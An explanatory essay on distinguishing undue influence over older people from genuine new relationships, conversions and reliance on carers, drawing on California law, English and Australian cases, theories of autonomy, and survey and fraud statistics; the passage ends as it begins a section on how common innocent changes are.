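# Distinguishing undue influence from legitimate new relationships, conversions and changes of heart

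## The cases that have to be told apart

Undue influence is influence that keeps a decision from counting as the person's own free choice, so that the law may set the decision aside. Courts deal with it mainly in disputes over wills, gifts and contracts, often after the person who made the decision has died. Social workers, doctors and relatives come across it earlier, when someone starts to worry about a new partner, church, political cause or carer. But people also freely fall in love late in life, find a faith or come to rely on a helper, and to an onlooker these changes can look just like manipulation.

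In an invented case, a widow of 78 meets a man at a bridge club. Over the next year she sees less of her two children, tells them little about him, and signs a new will that leaves him her house. In one version, he answers her telephone and tells callers she is asleep. He has persuaded her that her children only want her money, and he invented a tax bill to hurry her to a lawyer he had picked. In another version, she spends her weekends with him because she enjoys them. She tells her children little because her daughter took the news badly, and she leaves him the house so that he has somewhere to live if she dies before him. A neighbour would describe both versions the same way, as a widow who has met a new man, sees her family less, keeps some things from them and has changed her will.

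### California's definition

Since 1 January 2014 California has had a detailed statutory definition. The statute, which FindLaw's *California Code, Welfare and Institutions Code* reproduces, speaks of "excessive persuasion" that overcomes a person's free will, so that the person does something or holds back from doing it, with inequity as the result. A court must consider four factors:

- **The victim's vulnerability.** Illness, impaired thinking, emotional distress, isolation and dependency all count, and so does whether the influencer knew of them or should have known.
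- **The influencer's apparent authority.** The examples include relatives, care providers, lawyers, spiritual advisers and fiduciaries (people with a legal duty to act in another's interest).
- **The actions or tactics.** These include control over medication, sleep, information or company, the use of affection or intimidation, and haste or secrecy in changing property rights.
- **The equity of the result.** The court looks at what the victim lost, how far the result departs from earlier intentions, and whether a gift fits the services received and the length of the relationship.

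An unfair result does not by itself prove undue influence. In *Screening for Undue Influence*, Quinn (2016) pointed out to a conference of adult protection workers that the four factors need not all be present. The factors are to be weighed, and there is no score at which influence becomes undue.

The happy widow would do badly on them. She has lost a husband, which suggests loneliness and distress. Her partner has used affection, she has been secretive, and her new will departs from the old one to favour someone she has known for a year. The only missing element is persuasion that overcame her will, which is also the only one that nobody outside the relationship can see.

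The definition replaced an older one only for some purposes. California's Civil Code of 1872 referred to taking unfair advantage of another person's trust, weakness of mind or distress, and Quinn and Heisler (2019), in *Undue Influence*, note that it still governs contract disputes. Quinn, Goldman and colleagues (2010), in *Undue Influence*, reviewed the probate codes of all fifty American states, which cover wills and guardianship, and found no clear definition in any of them. California has since extended the 2014 wording to probate, but according to FindLaw's *California Code, Probate Code*, the legislature intended to leave the judge-made law in force. That law is stated in harsher terms, and the test in the 2002 case of *Rice v. Clark*, which Wachtel quotes in *50 State Undue Influence Project*, is pressure that amounts in effect to coercion. How much persuasion is too much is still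 disputed.

### Incapacity, fraud, duress and persuasion

People who contest a will or a contract usually plead several grounds at once, and the grounds are easy to confuse. Incapacity means that the person could not understand the decision well enough to make it. Maine's highest court explained in 1924 that without capacity there could be no will, and any question about influence would be pointless (*Rogers, In re the proposed will of Deering*, as reproduced on the case-law site Hall Approved). Undue influence therefore requires a person who can still decide. Mental weakness makes that person easier to overpower, but a California court held in *Estate of Olson* that a sound mind is not immune. Quinn and colleagues cite the case against the common belief that only impaired people succumb.

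A training case in Quinn's slides illustrates the same point. Two younger male friends whom Mrs D, a 93-year-old self-made millionaire, knew through business moved into one of her houses. They confined her to a room behind the garage and convinced her that the noises outside came from drug dealers. After a niece went to the police, the men coached Mrs D for tests of her mental state, and one of them married her on a trip to Reno. The justice of the peace later testified that she knew what she was doing. He may well have been right, but that would not settle whether she married freely.

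Fraud works through a false belief and duress through a threat, while undue influence can involve either but doesn't require them. The standard California example is *Odorizzi v. Bloomfield School District*, which Quinn and colleagues summarize. In June 1964 police arrested Odorizzi, a schoolteacher who was neither old nor impaired, on charges of homosexual activity. His superiors came to his home the next day and pressed him to sign a resignation, which he did. He later pleaded duress, fraud, mistake, incapacity and undue influence, and the appeal court found that only undue influence fitted the facts. It listed signs of excessive pressure: an unusual time, an unusual place, a demand to finish at once, great emphasis on the dangers of delay, several persuaders against one person, and no independent adviser.

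Judges also separate these grounds in practice. In a dispute over the 2015 will of Dolores Ormandy Neumann, a New York judge dismissed the objections of incapacity and affirmative fraud but left questions about undue influence open. The grounds are not always clearly separate, though. A Massachusetts opinion on Justia treats force, duress, threats and importunity (relentless pestering) as different ways of destroying a person's free agency.

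Courts allow ordinary persuasion and define it broadly. The Kansas opinion in *Ginter v. Ginter*, on Hall Approved, quotes an older ruling that nobody may complain of the influence of friendship, affection, argument or entreaty. In the Maine case, the court accepted even offering an inducement, so long as the person stayed free to refuse. AllLaw's *How "Undue Influence" Can Invalidate a Will* describes a wife who led the couple's estate planning and spoke to the lawyer about the new wills, although her husband had some dementia. The judge found no undue influence. She gained nothing under his will, which passed over an estranged daughter in favour of close friends.

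### Why innocent changes show the same signs

Relatives and professionals look for markers, observable signs thought to suggest undue influence, such as isolation, secrecy or a suddenly rewritten will. Each marker also has an innocent explanation, which differs with the kind of change.

**A new romance.** New couples withdraw from other people. Robin Dunbar's group at Oxford surveyed 540 people and found that those in a relationship had about four people in their inner circle where others had five. Since the partner is one of the four, as The Independent reported, the newcomer has displaced two others. Dunbar's explanation was simply that romance takes up time. His respondents were 28 on average, so the figure cannot be carried straight over to a woman of 78. Choi (2024), in *Marital History and Older Adults' Relationships with Adult Children*, comes closer to her situation, with data on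 1,873 older Americans. Remarried people had less frequent contact with their children than people in a continuous marriage, and more of them stopped naming their children as part of their social circle over the following years. Widowed and divorced people felt closer to their children than the continuously married did. A widow who remarries thus leaves a group with unusually close ties for one with unusually loose ties, and her children may experience as sudden estrangement what is the ordinary difference between the two. (Choi compared groups, so the size of the change within one family is a guess.)

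Secrecy is just as ordinary. Bulcroft (2019), in *Love and Sexuality in Later Life*, looked back on interviews with 35 people over 60 who were dating in and around Minneapolis in the 1980s. None reported strong support from their children. Many had told their families nothing, and one widow hid her boyfriend's shoes whenever her daughter visited. Some of the children's resistance seemed to come from wanting to protect their inheritance. *Life beyond the planned script* (2011), based on interviews with 20 Israeli couples who got together in old age, also treats secrecy as a way of living with an arrangement that others find odd. However, the Minneapolis daters did not hide their partners from their friends. That may be a useful difference from the case of Mrs D, whose companions kept everybody away.

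Even the widow's loneliness is consistent with both undue influence and a legitimate new relationship, because it makes her vulnerable under the statute and is also the most natural reason to want company. Devoted children do not remove it, according to a study reported in HealthDay's *Loneliness of widowhood isn't diminished by presence of adult children, study says* (2025). Bereavement sometimes brought parents and children closer without making the parents less lonely. The study used a German survey in which 475 people lost a spouse between 1996 and 2021, according to the publisher, Taylor & Francis.

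**A religious conversion.** Converts start to talk differently. Snow and Machalek (1983), in *The Convert as a Social Type*, studied members of a Buddhist movement new to America, along with the accounts of other converts, and identified four habits of speech and reasoning. Converts retell their past in the light of the new belief, explain events by a single scheme, stop comparing their faith with others as one among many, and act as converts in every part of their lives. The tactics that Quinn and colleagues collected from the literature on coercive persuasion include instilling new attitudes, suppressing old behaviours and defining the world as good against evil. Sincere conversion and coercive persuasion can both change how a person talks in these ways, so a son cannot tell from his newly converted mother's vocabulary whether somebody used such tactics on her or she came to the belief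 on her own.

Loosened family ties are also ambiguous. Greil and Rudy's *What Have We Learned from Process Models* discusses a well-known 1965 model of conversion in which the convert's attachments outside the group are "absent or neutralized". A recruiter may have cut them, or there may have been few to begin with. Scholars have disagreed about conversion for a century. Zinnbauer and Pargament (1998) trace attitudes from the favourable view of early psychologists such as William James to later fears of "thought reform".

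**A political shift.** Snow and Machalek concluded that converts can be identified by their rhetoric, whatever the content of their belief. If so, a retired teacher who takes up a new political cause may well acquire its slogans, reinterpret her working life and lose patience with old friends without anyone manipulating her. This extends their argument, since they interviewed members of a religious movement. Leo Tolstoy's will is a case on the border of politics and religion. Quinn and colleagues refer to *The Last Station*, a film about whether he should leave his literary estate to his family or to a group that promoted his philosophy of life, and they recognize in it many of the pressures from *Odorizzi*. They may be right about the pressure, but a man who had come to believe in that philosophy would also have had his own reason for the bequest.

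**Reliance on a carer.** This case overlaps most with undue influence, because the markers of undue influence nearly describe a carer's job. Somebody has to manage the medicines, decide when visitors may come and help with the bills, and a person who depends on this help will normally trust whoever gives it. One participant in the Taiwanese study by Huang, Huang and colleagues (2019), *New partnerships among single older adults*, a man of 78 with a failing memory and shaking hands, said he was fortunate to have his partner to rely on. By those markers, he is vulnerable and dependent. Gratitude can also explain a gift, and the California definition allows for this by comparing the gift with the services received.

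Some arrangements are harder to classify. Social workers told Quinn and colleagues about older people who knew that a carer was taking advantage of them but thought the arrangement worthwhile because they had nobody else. One worker called this "bartering". Under a former California statute that the state's Supreme Court interpreted, the care custodian of a dependent adult was among those who could not validly receive a gift under that adult's will. This rule avoided the need to classify such arrangements, but it applied to faithful carers as well as exploitative ones.

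### False positives, false negatives and the missing record

Anyone who judges these cases can make two kinds of error. A false positive is a legitimate relationship or change of mind wrongly flagged as undue influence, as when the happy widow's children persuade a court that her partner controls her. A false negative is a case of undue influence that no one detects. People who suspect undue influence more readily will catch more deceived widows and wrongly flag more happy ones. The ratio between the two depends on how common undue influence is among the people they assess.

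Missing undue influence and wrongly alleging it can both do harm. Quinn and colleagues describe a man of 80 with dementia whose daughter hired a housekeeper for him and later tried to dismiss her. He would not allow it. At that point he might have looked like a father defending a companion against an interfering child, but the housekeeper married him, emptied his bank accounts and left. A false accusation can deprive an older person of a partner or a trusted helper, or lead to a conservatorship, in which a court puts someone else in charge of the person's affairs. Experts who reviewed a draft screening tool for Quinn worried that conclusions unsupported by the evidence could cause harm. The accuser may also be the one applying pressure. In a will case before the Court of Common Pleas of Philadelphia, Dennis Sassa claimed that his cousin had unduly influenced their aunt. The judge upheld the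 will and thought that Dennis had badgered her about it. Dennis had read her earlier will without permission and taken it from her home.

We can seldom find out how often such judgments are right. A doctor who suspects a fracture can order an X-ray, but undue influence happens, as Quinn and colleagues put it, "behind closed doors without witnesses". In a will contest, the main witness, the person who made the will, is dead. When relatives challenged the will of a Ms Picillo before the Rhode Island Judiciary, the account of how she had listed her property and heirs came from one of the two women they accused. That woman testified that the two of them had only written down what Ms Picillo told them. A lawyer had also met Ms Picillo alone that evening, but many cases have no one who did the same.

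A verdict does not settle whether there was undue influence, because the judge has the same incomplete evidence and must apply a burden of proof. In the case described in Church Law & Tax's *Court Ruled Elderly Widow Was Not the Victim of "Undue Influence"*, the court required clear and convincing evidence that went beyond suspicion and conjecture. When a claim fails under that standard, there may have been no undue influence, or the family may have been unable to prove it.

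Asking the person, if she is alive, is of limited help, because a deceived widow may say that her new partner is good to her, just as a happy one will. With converts, the difficulty is inherent in their accounts. McKinnon, in *The sociology of conversion narratives*, asks how a sociologist can use a convert's account to explain the conversion when the conversion itself supplied its language.

The same gap affects the lists of markers. Quinn and colleagues chose 25 court files to review because investigators or researchers had already decided that undue influence was present. The professionals in their focus groups largely confirmed the markers in the literature, but many had been trained on the subject, which the researchers acknowledged might explain the agreement. The files can show that isolation and secrecy occur where investigators believe undue influence occurred, but not how often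 the same signs occur in contented couples and sincere converts.

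## What makes an influence undue

California's statute lists four factors for judges to consider, but leaves open what turns the persuasion of a vulnerable person into undue influence. Lawyers and philosophers have given several answers, which lead to different verdicts on the same people. Two cases illustrate the differences. In the first, which an English court decided in 1887, a woman joined a religious order out of sincere belief and gave it almost everything she owned. In the second, which is hypothetical, a widower of 80 marries the paid carer who has looked after him for three years and signs his house over to her. He loves her and understands what he is signing. She is fond of him and also knows what the house is worth.

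### The formula in *Etridge*

The leading modern statement of English law on undue influence is the House of Lords' *Royal Bank of Scotland v. Etridge* (2001), which decided eight appeals that each began when a wife put up her share of the family home as security for the debts of her husband or his company. Lord Nicholls, whose opinion all the other judges supported, said that courts look at how a person's intention came about. Influence is undue whenever the consent it produced "ought not fairly to be treated as the expression of a person's free will". He thought it impossible to be more precise, because people acquire and use influence in too many ways.

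The formula covers both the means one person used and the quality of the other person's consent. The word "fairly" leaves the judge to decide how improper the means or how impaired the consent must be. A claimant does not have to show that the transaction left her worse off, although people rarely go to court over transactions that did them no harm.

Lord Nicholls also explained why the law treats marriage differently from relationships such as doctor and patient or solicitor and client. In those relationships, the law assumes that one side has influence over the other. It doesn't assume this of husband and wife, because there is nothing strange in one spouse giving the other a great deal out of affection. The widower's wedding would therefore change how a court saw the same gift to the same woman. Giving a house to a paid carer calls for an explanation, and being married to her would largely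 explain it. The judge could still take account of the opportunities for abuse that a spouse's trust creates.

### *Allcard v Skinner*

In 1868 a London vicar, Mr Nihill, introduced Miss Allcard to the Sisters of the Poor, an Anglican sisterhood that did charitable work. She was 26 and had recently inherited money from her father. *Allcard v Skinner* (Allen, 2022), a study of her later lawsuit, recounts that she joined formally in 1870, took a vow of poverty, and from 1871 gave money and railway stock to Miss Skinner, who led the sisterhood. In 1879 she left to become a Roman Catholic. Six years later she sued to recover gifts of £10,171, roughly £1.35 million in 2020 prices.

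Nobody had cheated Miss Allcard, and the judges found no pressure on her "except the inevitable pressure of the vows and rules" (Ridge, 2003, *The Equitable Doctrine of Undue Influence*). Neither Miss Skinner nor Mr Nihill had kept any of the money, and most of it had gone to charitable work with Miss Allcard's willing help. The trial judge, Mr Justice Kekewich, rejected her claim. The Spectator reported in February 1887 that he thought her a free agent, an unusually intelligent woman who had known exactly what she was doing and had gone on signing cheques for years.

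The Court of Appeal disagreed because it looked at a later moment. Kekewich had given most weight to her decision to enter the sisterhood, when she had talked to her brother, a barrister. Lord Justice Bowen thought her condition when she made each gift mattered instead. By 1874, when she transferred the stock in dispute, she had promised to obey Miss Skinner and to ask no outsider for advice without Miss Skinner's consent. One rule required a sister who was being reprimanded to hear her superior's voice as the voice of God. All three appeal judges thought these gifts were open to challenge, and two of them dismissed the claim only because she had waited too long to bring it.

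Yet the judges accepted that her vocation was real. Lord Justice Lindley, who called religious influence the most dangerous and powerful of all, also said that she had bound herself by "her own free choice". Bowen added that people moved by strong religious feeling may dispose of their property as they like and are "not the less free because they are enthusiasts". The judges doubted only the gift. Her vow gave her a reason to part with her money, but it did not determine who should get it. Lindley pointed out that she could have given it to the poor, but she gave it to the woman she had promised to obey, who evidently expected it.

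The case therefore supports the view that a court can question a transfer without declaring the relationship or the belief behind it false. The judges would have returned only what was left unspent. Lord Justice Cotton thought it unfair to make Miss Skinner personally repay money that had gone to causes both women supported at the time. This remedy would not have called Miss Allcard's years as a sister into question. In the same way, a judge could undo the transfer of the widower's house without affecting his marriage, and a worried daughter could ask her father to see his own lawyer about the house without asking him to give up his wife.

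The distinction is harder to maintain in practice. English society in the 1880s deeply distrusted sisterhoods and suspected them of preying on wealthy daughters, and Allen thinks it was very unlikely that Miss Skinner would be allowed to keep the gifts. By his count, the Australian supreme courts have decided six religious cases since 2000 and found undue influence in all six. That may only mean that the worst gifts reach court, but it could also mean that judges who set out to examine a transfer end up judging the religion.

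### What independent advice can prove

Miss Skinner's defence failed because Miss Allcard had not received advice. But Kekewich had accepted that Miss Allcard would have rejected any such advice "as a temptation of the evil one", so it is not obvious what difference it would have made.

An outside lawyer can make sure that a donor understands what she is giving up, but in *Etridge* Lord Nicholls held that this is not enough, since a person can understand a large gift and still be acting under somebody's influence. The advice helps the recipient only if it had an "emancipating effect", which the court must decide on all the evidence. Explaining to the widower that he could lose his home if the marriage fails would test his understanding, but to test his independence, the lawyer would also have to see him alone and find out who first suggested the transfer and whether he would feel able to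 put it off.

Lawyers also disagree about whether the donor must follow the advice. Kekewich thought it was enough that she had received it. Ridge quotes a leading equity textbook's view that advice proves little if the donor ignored it. Taken at face value, this view makes advice against a gift useless, because a donor who follows it makes no gift and one who ignores it strengthens the suspicion. Ridge argues that proper advice should be enough, even if the donor ignored it, when the recipient took nothing for herself and both sides acted on a shared belief. If the recipient profits, Ridge thinks there should be signs that the donor seriously considered the advice before going ahead.

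Her example of a recipient who profits is *Quek v Beggs*, an Australian case. Mrs Quek was dying, had broken with her children, and relied almost entirely on her Baptist pastor and his wife. She gave the pastor most of what she had because she believed God wanted him to build a house for his retirement. On a generous reading, he sincerely believed it too. She never changed her mind, but her children sued after her death and the court set the gifts aside. The carer who receives the widower's house resembles the pastor more than Miss Skinner.

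### Impaired consent

Peter Birks and Chin Nyuk Yin argued in *On the Nature of Undue Influence* that a court steps in because the donor depended so heavily on the other person that her consent was defective, and that the recipient need not have done anything wrong. This fits *Allcard* well, since Miss Skinner behaved well and Miss Allcard had promised to give up her independent judgment.

An investigator who accepted this account would study the donor, asking whether the widower ever disagrees with his wife or has refused her anything, whether he still makes other decisions himself, and whether he can explain the gift in his own words when she is out of the room. His wife's motives would hardly matter, so even a kind woman could lose the house because her husband had become unable to imagine saying no to her.

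The account fits less well with *Hartigan*, a 2002 Australian case that Ridge discusses. Mrs Hartigan was 36, married and pregnant with her third child when she gave her farm, her only substantial asset, to the Hare Krishna movement. Nobody had tried to deceive or overbear her. The judge ordered the gift undone, reasoning that it may be wrong to keep a gift even when it was the donor's own idea and she fully understood and intended it. If only impaired consent can justify that order, either the judge was mistaken or Mrs Hartigan's consent was impaired in a way he did not describe. Spivack (2010), in *Why the Testamentary Doctrine of Undue Influence Should Be Abolished*, objects more fundamentally that the search for a purely free will is futile. She borrows Aristotle's example of a captain who does not want to lose his cargo but chooses to throw it overboard in a storm.

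Birks and Chin can fairly reply that their account doesn't require a purely free will. Everyone depends on other people to some extent, and a court only has to recognize dependence far beyond the ordinary. But devotion can also make people extremely dependent, so their account could mistake a contented nun or a happy husband for a victim of undue influence.

### Exploitation

Rick Bigwood focused on the stronger party, and Ridge largely agrees. Someone who has gained another person's trust must not use it for her own ends, and the law intervenes when she does. Lindley had said something similar in *Allcard*. As quoted in The Spectator's *Enthusiasm and Its Responsibilities*, he based the doctrine on saving people from being "victimised by other people" rather than from their own folly. The chapter *Undue Influence and Exploitation* adds a reason for treating close relationships differently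 from ordinary business. Most contracts are between people who are friendly but wary, whereas intimate trust gives one side an opening to exploit the other.

Here the recipient's conduct matters most: who raised the subject of the gift, who chose the lawyer, whether anyone hurried the donor or kept visitors away, and what happened to the money afterwards. Spivack describes a Pennsylvania case in which the record on these points was unusually clear. Roger Jacobs visited the elderly Rose Lakatosh once or twice a day, drove her to appointments and did her chores. He suggested that she give him power of attorney, which let him manage her property. His second cousin drafted a will that left him all but $1,000 of her $268,000 estate. He moved more than $128,000 to himself and a girlfriend whom Lakatosh did not know, while Lakatosh lived in filth with her taxes unpaid. A devoted friend might have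 visited as often, and Lakatosh had called him an "angel of mercy", but a devoted friend would not have used the power of attorney as he did. By contrast, if the widower's wife urged him to tell his children and to find his own lawyer, her influence would not be undue, however much he needed her.

*Allcard* is hard to explain on this account, because Miss Skinner exploited nobody. Ridge answers that courts presume abuse as a precaution, because in such a one-sided relationship abuse is likely and almost impossible to prove. The recipient can still rebut the presumption. This justifies the result, but it treats a blameless woman as though she had done wrong.

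A definition based only on bad conduct would avoid that problem. The United Nations Committee on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities adopted one for people who help others make decisions. It requires signs of fear, aggression, threat, deception or manipulation, and Craigie (2021), in *Conceptualising ‘Undue Influence’ in Decision-Making Support for People with Mental Disabilities*, criticizes it as narrow. Under this test, Miss Skinner and a gentle wife would both be cleared of undue influence, and so would anyone whose victim obeys without being threatened.

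### The norms of the relationship

In Mindy Chen-Wishart's theory, influence becomes undue when somebody breaks the expectations that people in a given relationship may properly have of each other. Craigie's summary gives the example of an adult child who guarantees a parent's debt. Where people value family interests and deference to parents highly, a court is unlikely to find undue influence in such a guarantee. Chen-Wishart means her theory to justify judges' decisions as well as describe them. In her view, the breach of these expectations justifies the state in undoing the transaction.

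*Hartigan* makes more sense in these terms. The judge concluded from evidence about the Hare Krishna scriptures that a mother of young children was not expected to give away her property. He thought the movement's two local representatives should have corrected her and arranged independent advice. They had not set out to exploit her, but they had failed her by their own community's standards. To apply the theory, an investigator would need to know what members of the group normally give, what its leaders normally refuse, and whether the recipient behaved as others in the same role do.

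The widower's case is difficult because his wife has also been his paid carer, and a paid carer should not accept a client's house, though a wife may accept her husband's. Much then depends on when the idea of the gift arose, which letters or a lawyer's file might reveal.

Relying on norms also favours people who live conventionally. In *Allcard*, Lindley asked whether friendship, charity or the other "ordinary motives on which ordinary men act" could account for the gift. Ridge wonders whether that test is biased against large gifts to minority religions. Spivack argues that American juries overlook genuine mutual dependence between unrelated people because it is unlike anything in their own lives. Relying on norms can also miss undue influence, since a domineering husband in a traditional marriage may break no local norm. A defender of Chen-Wishart can reply that the relevant norms are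 those of the relationship rather than of the majority, and that nearly every relationship of trust includes a duty to look after the weaker party. This reply helps in Mrs Hartigan's case, because her community had such a standard, but it helps less when a community expects its members to give everything.

### Endorsement and personal history

Philosophers have mostly approached undue influence through autonomy, or what makes a desire or choice a person's own. They did not write their theories as tests for undoing gifts, so a conclusion about whether someone acted autonomously does not automatically settle whether their gift should be undone.

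Harry Frankfurt observed in *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971) that people have desires about their own desires. One drug addict hates his craving and wishes it would not move him, while another is glad of it. On Frankfurt's account, people act of their own free will when they are moved by desires that they want to be moved by. Miss Allcard in 1874 would have met this test easily, since she wanted to want poverty. The widower would also meet it if he is glad to love his wife, but he would fail if he said that he can never refuse her and wishes he could. Evidence would come from talking with him privately, preferably more than once, to find out whether he has reservations.

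The weakness is that a thorough manipulator changes both levels. If the carer has taught the widower to despise his old life, he will endorse his new desires as warmly as a man who changed by himself. Frankfurt accepted this, arguing in later work that if someone wholeheartedly stands behind what he does, how he came to be that way makes no difference to his responsibility. Nobody chooses what forms their character, and most people owe their deepest values to parents they did not choose. As a claim about the widower's responsibility, this is hard to refute, but it does not settle whether his new wife should keep a house that she obtained by lying to him.

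Alfred Mele's *Autonomous Agents* (1995) contains the best-known counterexample. Ann is a philosopher who has made herself single-minded about her work. Beth is as gifted but has other interests, so their dean has brainwashers secretly give her Ann's values. Beth wakes up as committed as Ann and approves of her new commitment. No examination of their present minds could tell them apart, but Mele concludes that Ann is autonomous in this respect and Beth is not, because the brainwashers bypassed Beth's capacity to control her own mental life.

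John Christman's *Autonomy and Personal History* (1991) turned the same concern into something closer to a test. Roughly, a desire is a person's own if she did not resist the way it developed, or would not have resisted had she paid attention to it. She must also be able to reflect without self-deception or anything that blocks reflection. This suggests telling the person how the change came about. Suppose the widower learns that his wife threw away his daughter's letters. If he says he would never have drifted away from his daughter had he known, he has himself rejected part of the process, without anyone else having to decide what he ought to value.

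Historical accounts need the most evidence about the period for which there is usually the least. They also seem to make ordinary life suspect, because people do not reason their way into love, and many converts do not reason their way into faith. Christman can answer that he does not require reasoning, only that the person would not object to the process if she saw it clearly. It is harder to decide when to ask her. Miss Allcard did eventually object to her gifts, but her objection also had a history. It came only after she had changed religion again, and the Spectator mentions that her first Catholic director had discouraged her from claiming the money back.

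### Relational autonomy

These accounts can give the impression that an autonomous person decides alone. Jennifer Nedelsky argued in *Reconceiving Autonomy* (1989) that people become able to direct their own lives through relationships with parents, teachers, friends and others. *Relational Autonomy* (2000), edited by Catriona Mackenzie and Natalie Stoljar, collects feminist theories that start from this idea. Craigie applies a similar thought to people who need help with decisions. If someone asks a friend for help deciding about a loan, and the friend only hands over the information and writes down the answer, most of us would say the friend had done the job badly.

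The widower's reliance on his wife is then no evidence either way, and the test is how it affects him over time. She may take him to the eye clinic, dial his daughter's number and argue with him about the news, so that he can do more than he could before they met. Or he may see fewer people and do less, until he goes without lunch if he disagrees with her. A visitor who came every few months could notice the difference, which makes this one of the easier accounts to apply.

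The relational account has difficulty with chosen obedience. Some relational theorists hold that a person who has absorbed norms of subservience is not autonomous even if she endorses them. On that view, neither Miss Allcard's gift nor her vocation was autonomous, and probably neither is the vocation of any nun under a strict rule. Other relational theorists avoid this false positive by judging the conditions of the choice instead of its content, such as whether she could hear other views and whether she could leave. On the available evidence, the sisterhood did poorly on both. Miss Allcard needed permission to seek advice, and when she spoke of leaving, Miss Skinner told her that she was bound for life, though she did eventually leave.

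### Transformative experience

Relatives often argue from the person's past, pointing out that she was never religious or that he always said the house would go to the children. L. A. Paul's *Transformative Experience* (2014) helps explain why such remarks prove less than they seem to. Paul discusses experiences that both teach people something they could not have learned any other way and change what they care about most, such as having a first child. She also gives the fanciful example of becoming a vampire. Humans cannot know what being a vampire is like, and once they become vampires they will judge their new lives by a vampire's preferences. They therefore cannot decide by working out in advance how much they will value the result.

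Before a conversion or a late love, people may be unable to tell what they will value afterwards. If so, "she would never have wanted this before" will be true of many sincere converts as well as many manipulated people, so it does little to distinguish the two groups. A widower's old promise to his children, for example, shows what he wanted before he knew what his new marriage would be like.

The argument has limits, and a manipulator could easily abuse it. Critics of Paul have pointed out that an earlier self can learn something from other people who have been through the change. Paul can reply that those people are speaking from their altered preferences. By the same reasoning, the convert's present happiness is no better as evidence that the change was free. Some earlier preferences are also about how a person is treated rather than how they live. If the widower always hated being lied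 to, nothing in Paul's argument suggests that marriage has made him a poor judge of it. Old statements are also more informative when no great experience explains the change, as when a man with no new love or faith suddenly disinherits his children in favour of his accountant.

If Paul is right, it matters whether the person knew her choice would change her, and how much she gave away before she could find out what the change was like. The Court of Appeal said of Miss Allcard that "it never occurred to her that she should ever wish to leave". If a trustee had held her railway stock, she could have lived in poverty just as sincerely.

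## How rare undue influence is and what that does to a warning sign

An investigator who has defined undue influence still has to recognize it from outside, usually by its markers. How much she can learn from a marker depends on the base rate, which is the share of her cases that involve undue influence. If that share is tiny, even a good marker will turn up mostly in innocent cases, because there are so many more of them.

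### Surveys of older people

Hardly anyone has tried to count undue influence itself. *Susceptibility to Undue Influence* (Herrmann, Whaley and colleagues, 2021) cites a Canadian survey as one of the few attempts. In that survey, 0.4% of older people reported that someone had tried to influence them to change their will.

For the *National Survey on Abuse of the Elderly in Canada*, Podnieks, Pillemer and colleagues interviewed 2,008 people aged 65 and over by telephone in the spring of 1989. All lived in private homes, and the response rate was 85 to 90%. The researchers asked whether anyone the person knew had done any of six things since the person turned 65, including trying to influence a will, trying to trick the person out of money and trying to get the house signed over. About 2.5% reported at least one of the six, which the researchers called material abuse.

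The 0.4% figure is unreliable. It represents about eight people, so chance alone could have put it anywhere between roughly 0.2% and 0.8%. The question also covered failed attempts and legitimate persuasion, such as a daughter arguing that her brother had already had his share. But it missed people who had come to think of the new will as their own idea, as victims of successful undue influence might well do. No nursing home residents took part. These errors push the estimate in opposite directions, and no one knows which is larger, so 0.4% is only a stand-in for the real rate.

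The question also covered about eight years for the average respondent, who was 73, so the result isn't a yearly rate. For a single year, the best Canadian source is McDonald's *Into the Light* (2016), a telephone survey of 8,163 people aged 55 and over living in the community. Seven of them, or 0.1%, said that in the past twelve months someone they trusted had forced or misled them into changing a will or other document. On a broader question, 1.1% said that someone they trusted had made them do something against their will.

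Financial abuse is more common than undue influence, but the two are different. A grandson who steals his grandmother's bank card abuses her financially without influencing any of her decisions. McDonald found a yearly rate of 2.6%, and most estimates from elsewhere are higher. *The prevalence, severity and chronicity of abuse towards older men*, a survey of 1,908 men in several European countries, found 4.2%. A meta-analysis by Yon and colleagues, which *The Depths of Elder Abuse* summarizes, pooled 52 studies from 28 countries and found 6.8%. Some of the spread must come from differing definitions. In McDonald's survey, only 0.7% of respondents felt they had been financially abused, about a quarter of the share who met her definition. The rest may not have recognized the abuse, or her definition may have included quarrels over money that the people involved thought ordinary.

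Under-reporting to the authorities is a separate and severe problem. Only about one in 25 of the 1989 victims of material abuse had told the police. Podnieks and colleagues describe a typical victim, a composite called Mr G, whose nephew kept pressing him to change his will. He told nobody because he didn't want people talking about it. A telephone survey can count victims like him who are missing from police files, but only if they are willing to tell a stranger.

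Rates may be higher in institutions, which both Canadian surveys left out. Herrmann and colleagues mention a study in which over 10% of Irish nursing home staff had seen either a resident come under undue pressure to change a will or a solicitor visit a resident who lacked capacity. This figure cannot be turned into a rate per resident because it is a share of staff, each of whom may have looked after hundreds of residents.

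The surveys also differ on who is responsible. In 1989, friends, neighbours and acquaintances accounted for 40% of the material abuse and sons and daughters for 29%. In McDonald's survey, children and grandchildren accounted for 37% of the financial abuse and friends for only 8%. Older people generally have more dealings with their children than with any one friend, so neither survey shows how much risk a particular friend or child poses. Still, the later survey doesn't support a family in suspecting only the newcomer.

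### Romance fraud

Figures for romance fraud come mostly from complaints. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection agency, recorded 55,604 complaints about romance scams in the first nine months of 2025, up 22% on a year earlier, with losses of more than $1.16 billion, according to Global Dating Insights' *Romance Scams Outpace Other Fraud Types at $1.16 Billion*. For the whole year, the FTC (2026) gives a loss of $2,020 per person. (It also gives a total of $1.48 million, which must be a slip for billion.)

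At that pace there would be about 74,000 complaints a year, or fewer than three for every 10,000 of the roughly 270 million adults in the United States. The true number of victims is certainly higher. An FTC official acknowledges in The Spokesman-Review's *Americans lost a record $15.9 billion to scams in 2025, FTC says* that reported fraud losses are only a fraction of actual losses. The size of that fraction is unknown. People over 60 reported losing $2.4 billion to fraud of all kinds in 2024, and FOX 13's *FTC finds spike in reported losses from fraud among seniors* reports that the FTC estimates their actual losses at between $10.1 billion and $81.5 billion.

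The true losses would then be between four and 34 times the reported ones. If romance scam complaints fell short by the same factors, between about 0.1% and 0.9% of American adults would be victims each year. This calculation is crude because it applies a ratio of dollars to a number of people, and a few enormous losses can greatly change the dollar total. Reported losses also fluctuate from year to year. In Australia, those from romance scams fell from $34.3 million in 2023 to $23.6 million in 2024, but the 2025 losses had passed the 2024 total by September, according to Consumer Affairs Victoria's *Romance scams surged again last year* (2026).

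Romance fraud figures are also a poor guide to the risk from late-life partners in general, including the man from the bridge club. The typical romance scammer has met the victim only online, whereas the widow's children can meet her new partner in person. The figures are a reasonable guide to the risk from online suitors who ask for money.

### How common the innocent changes are

The comparison also depends on how often people change their lives without anyone manipulating them. Again, it matters whether a figure covers a moment, a year or a lifetime.

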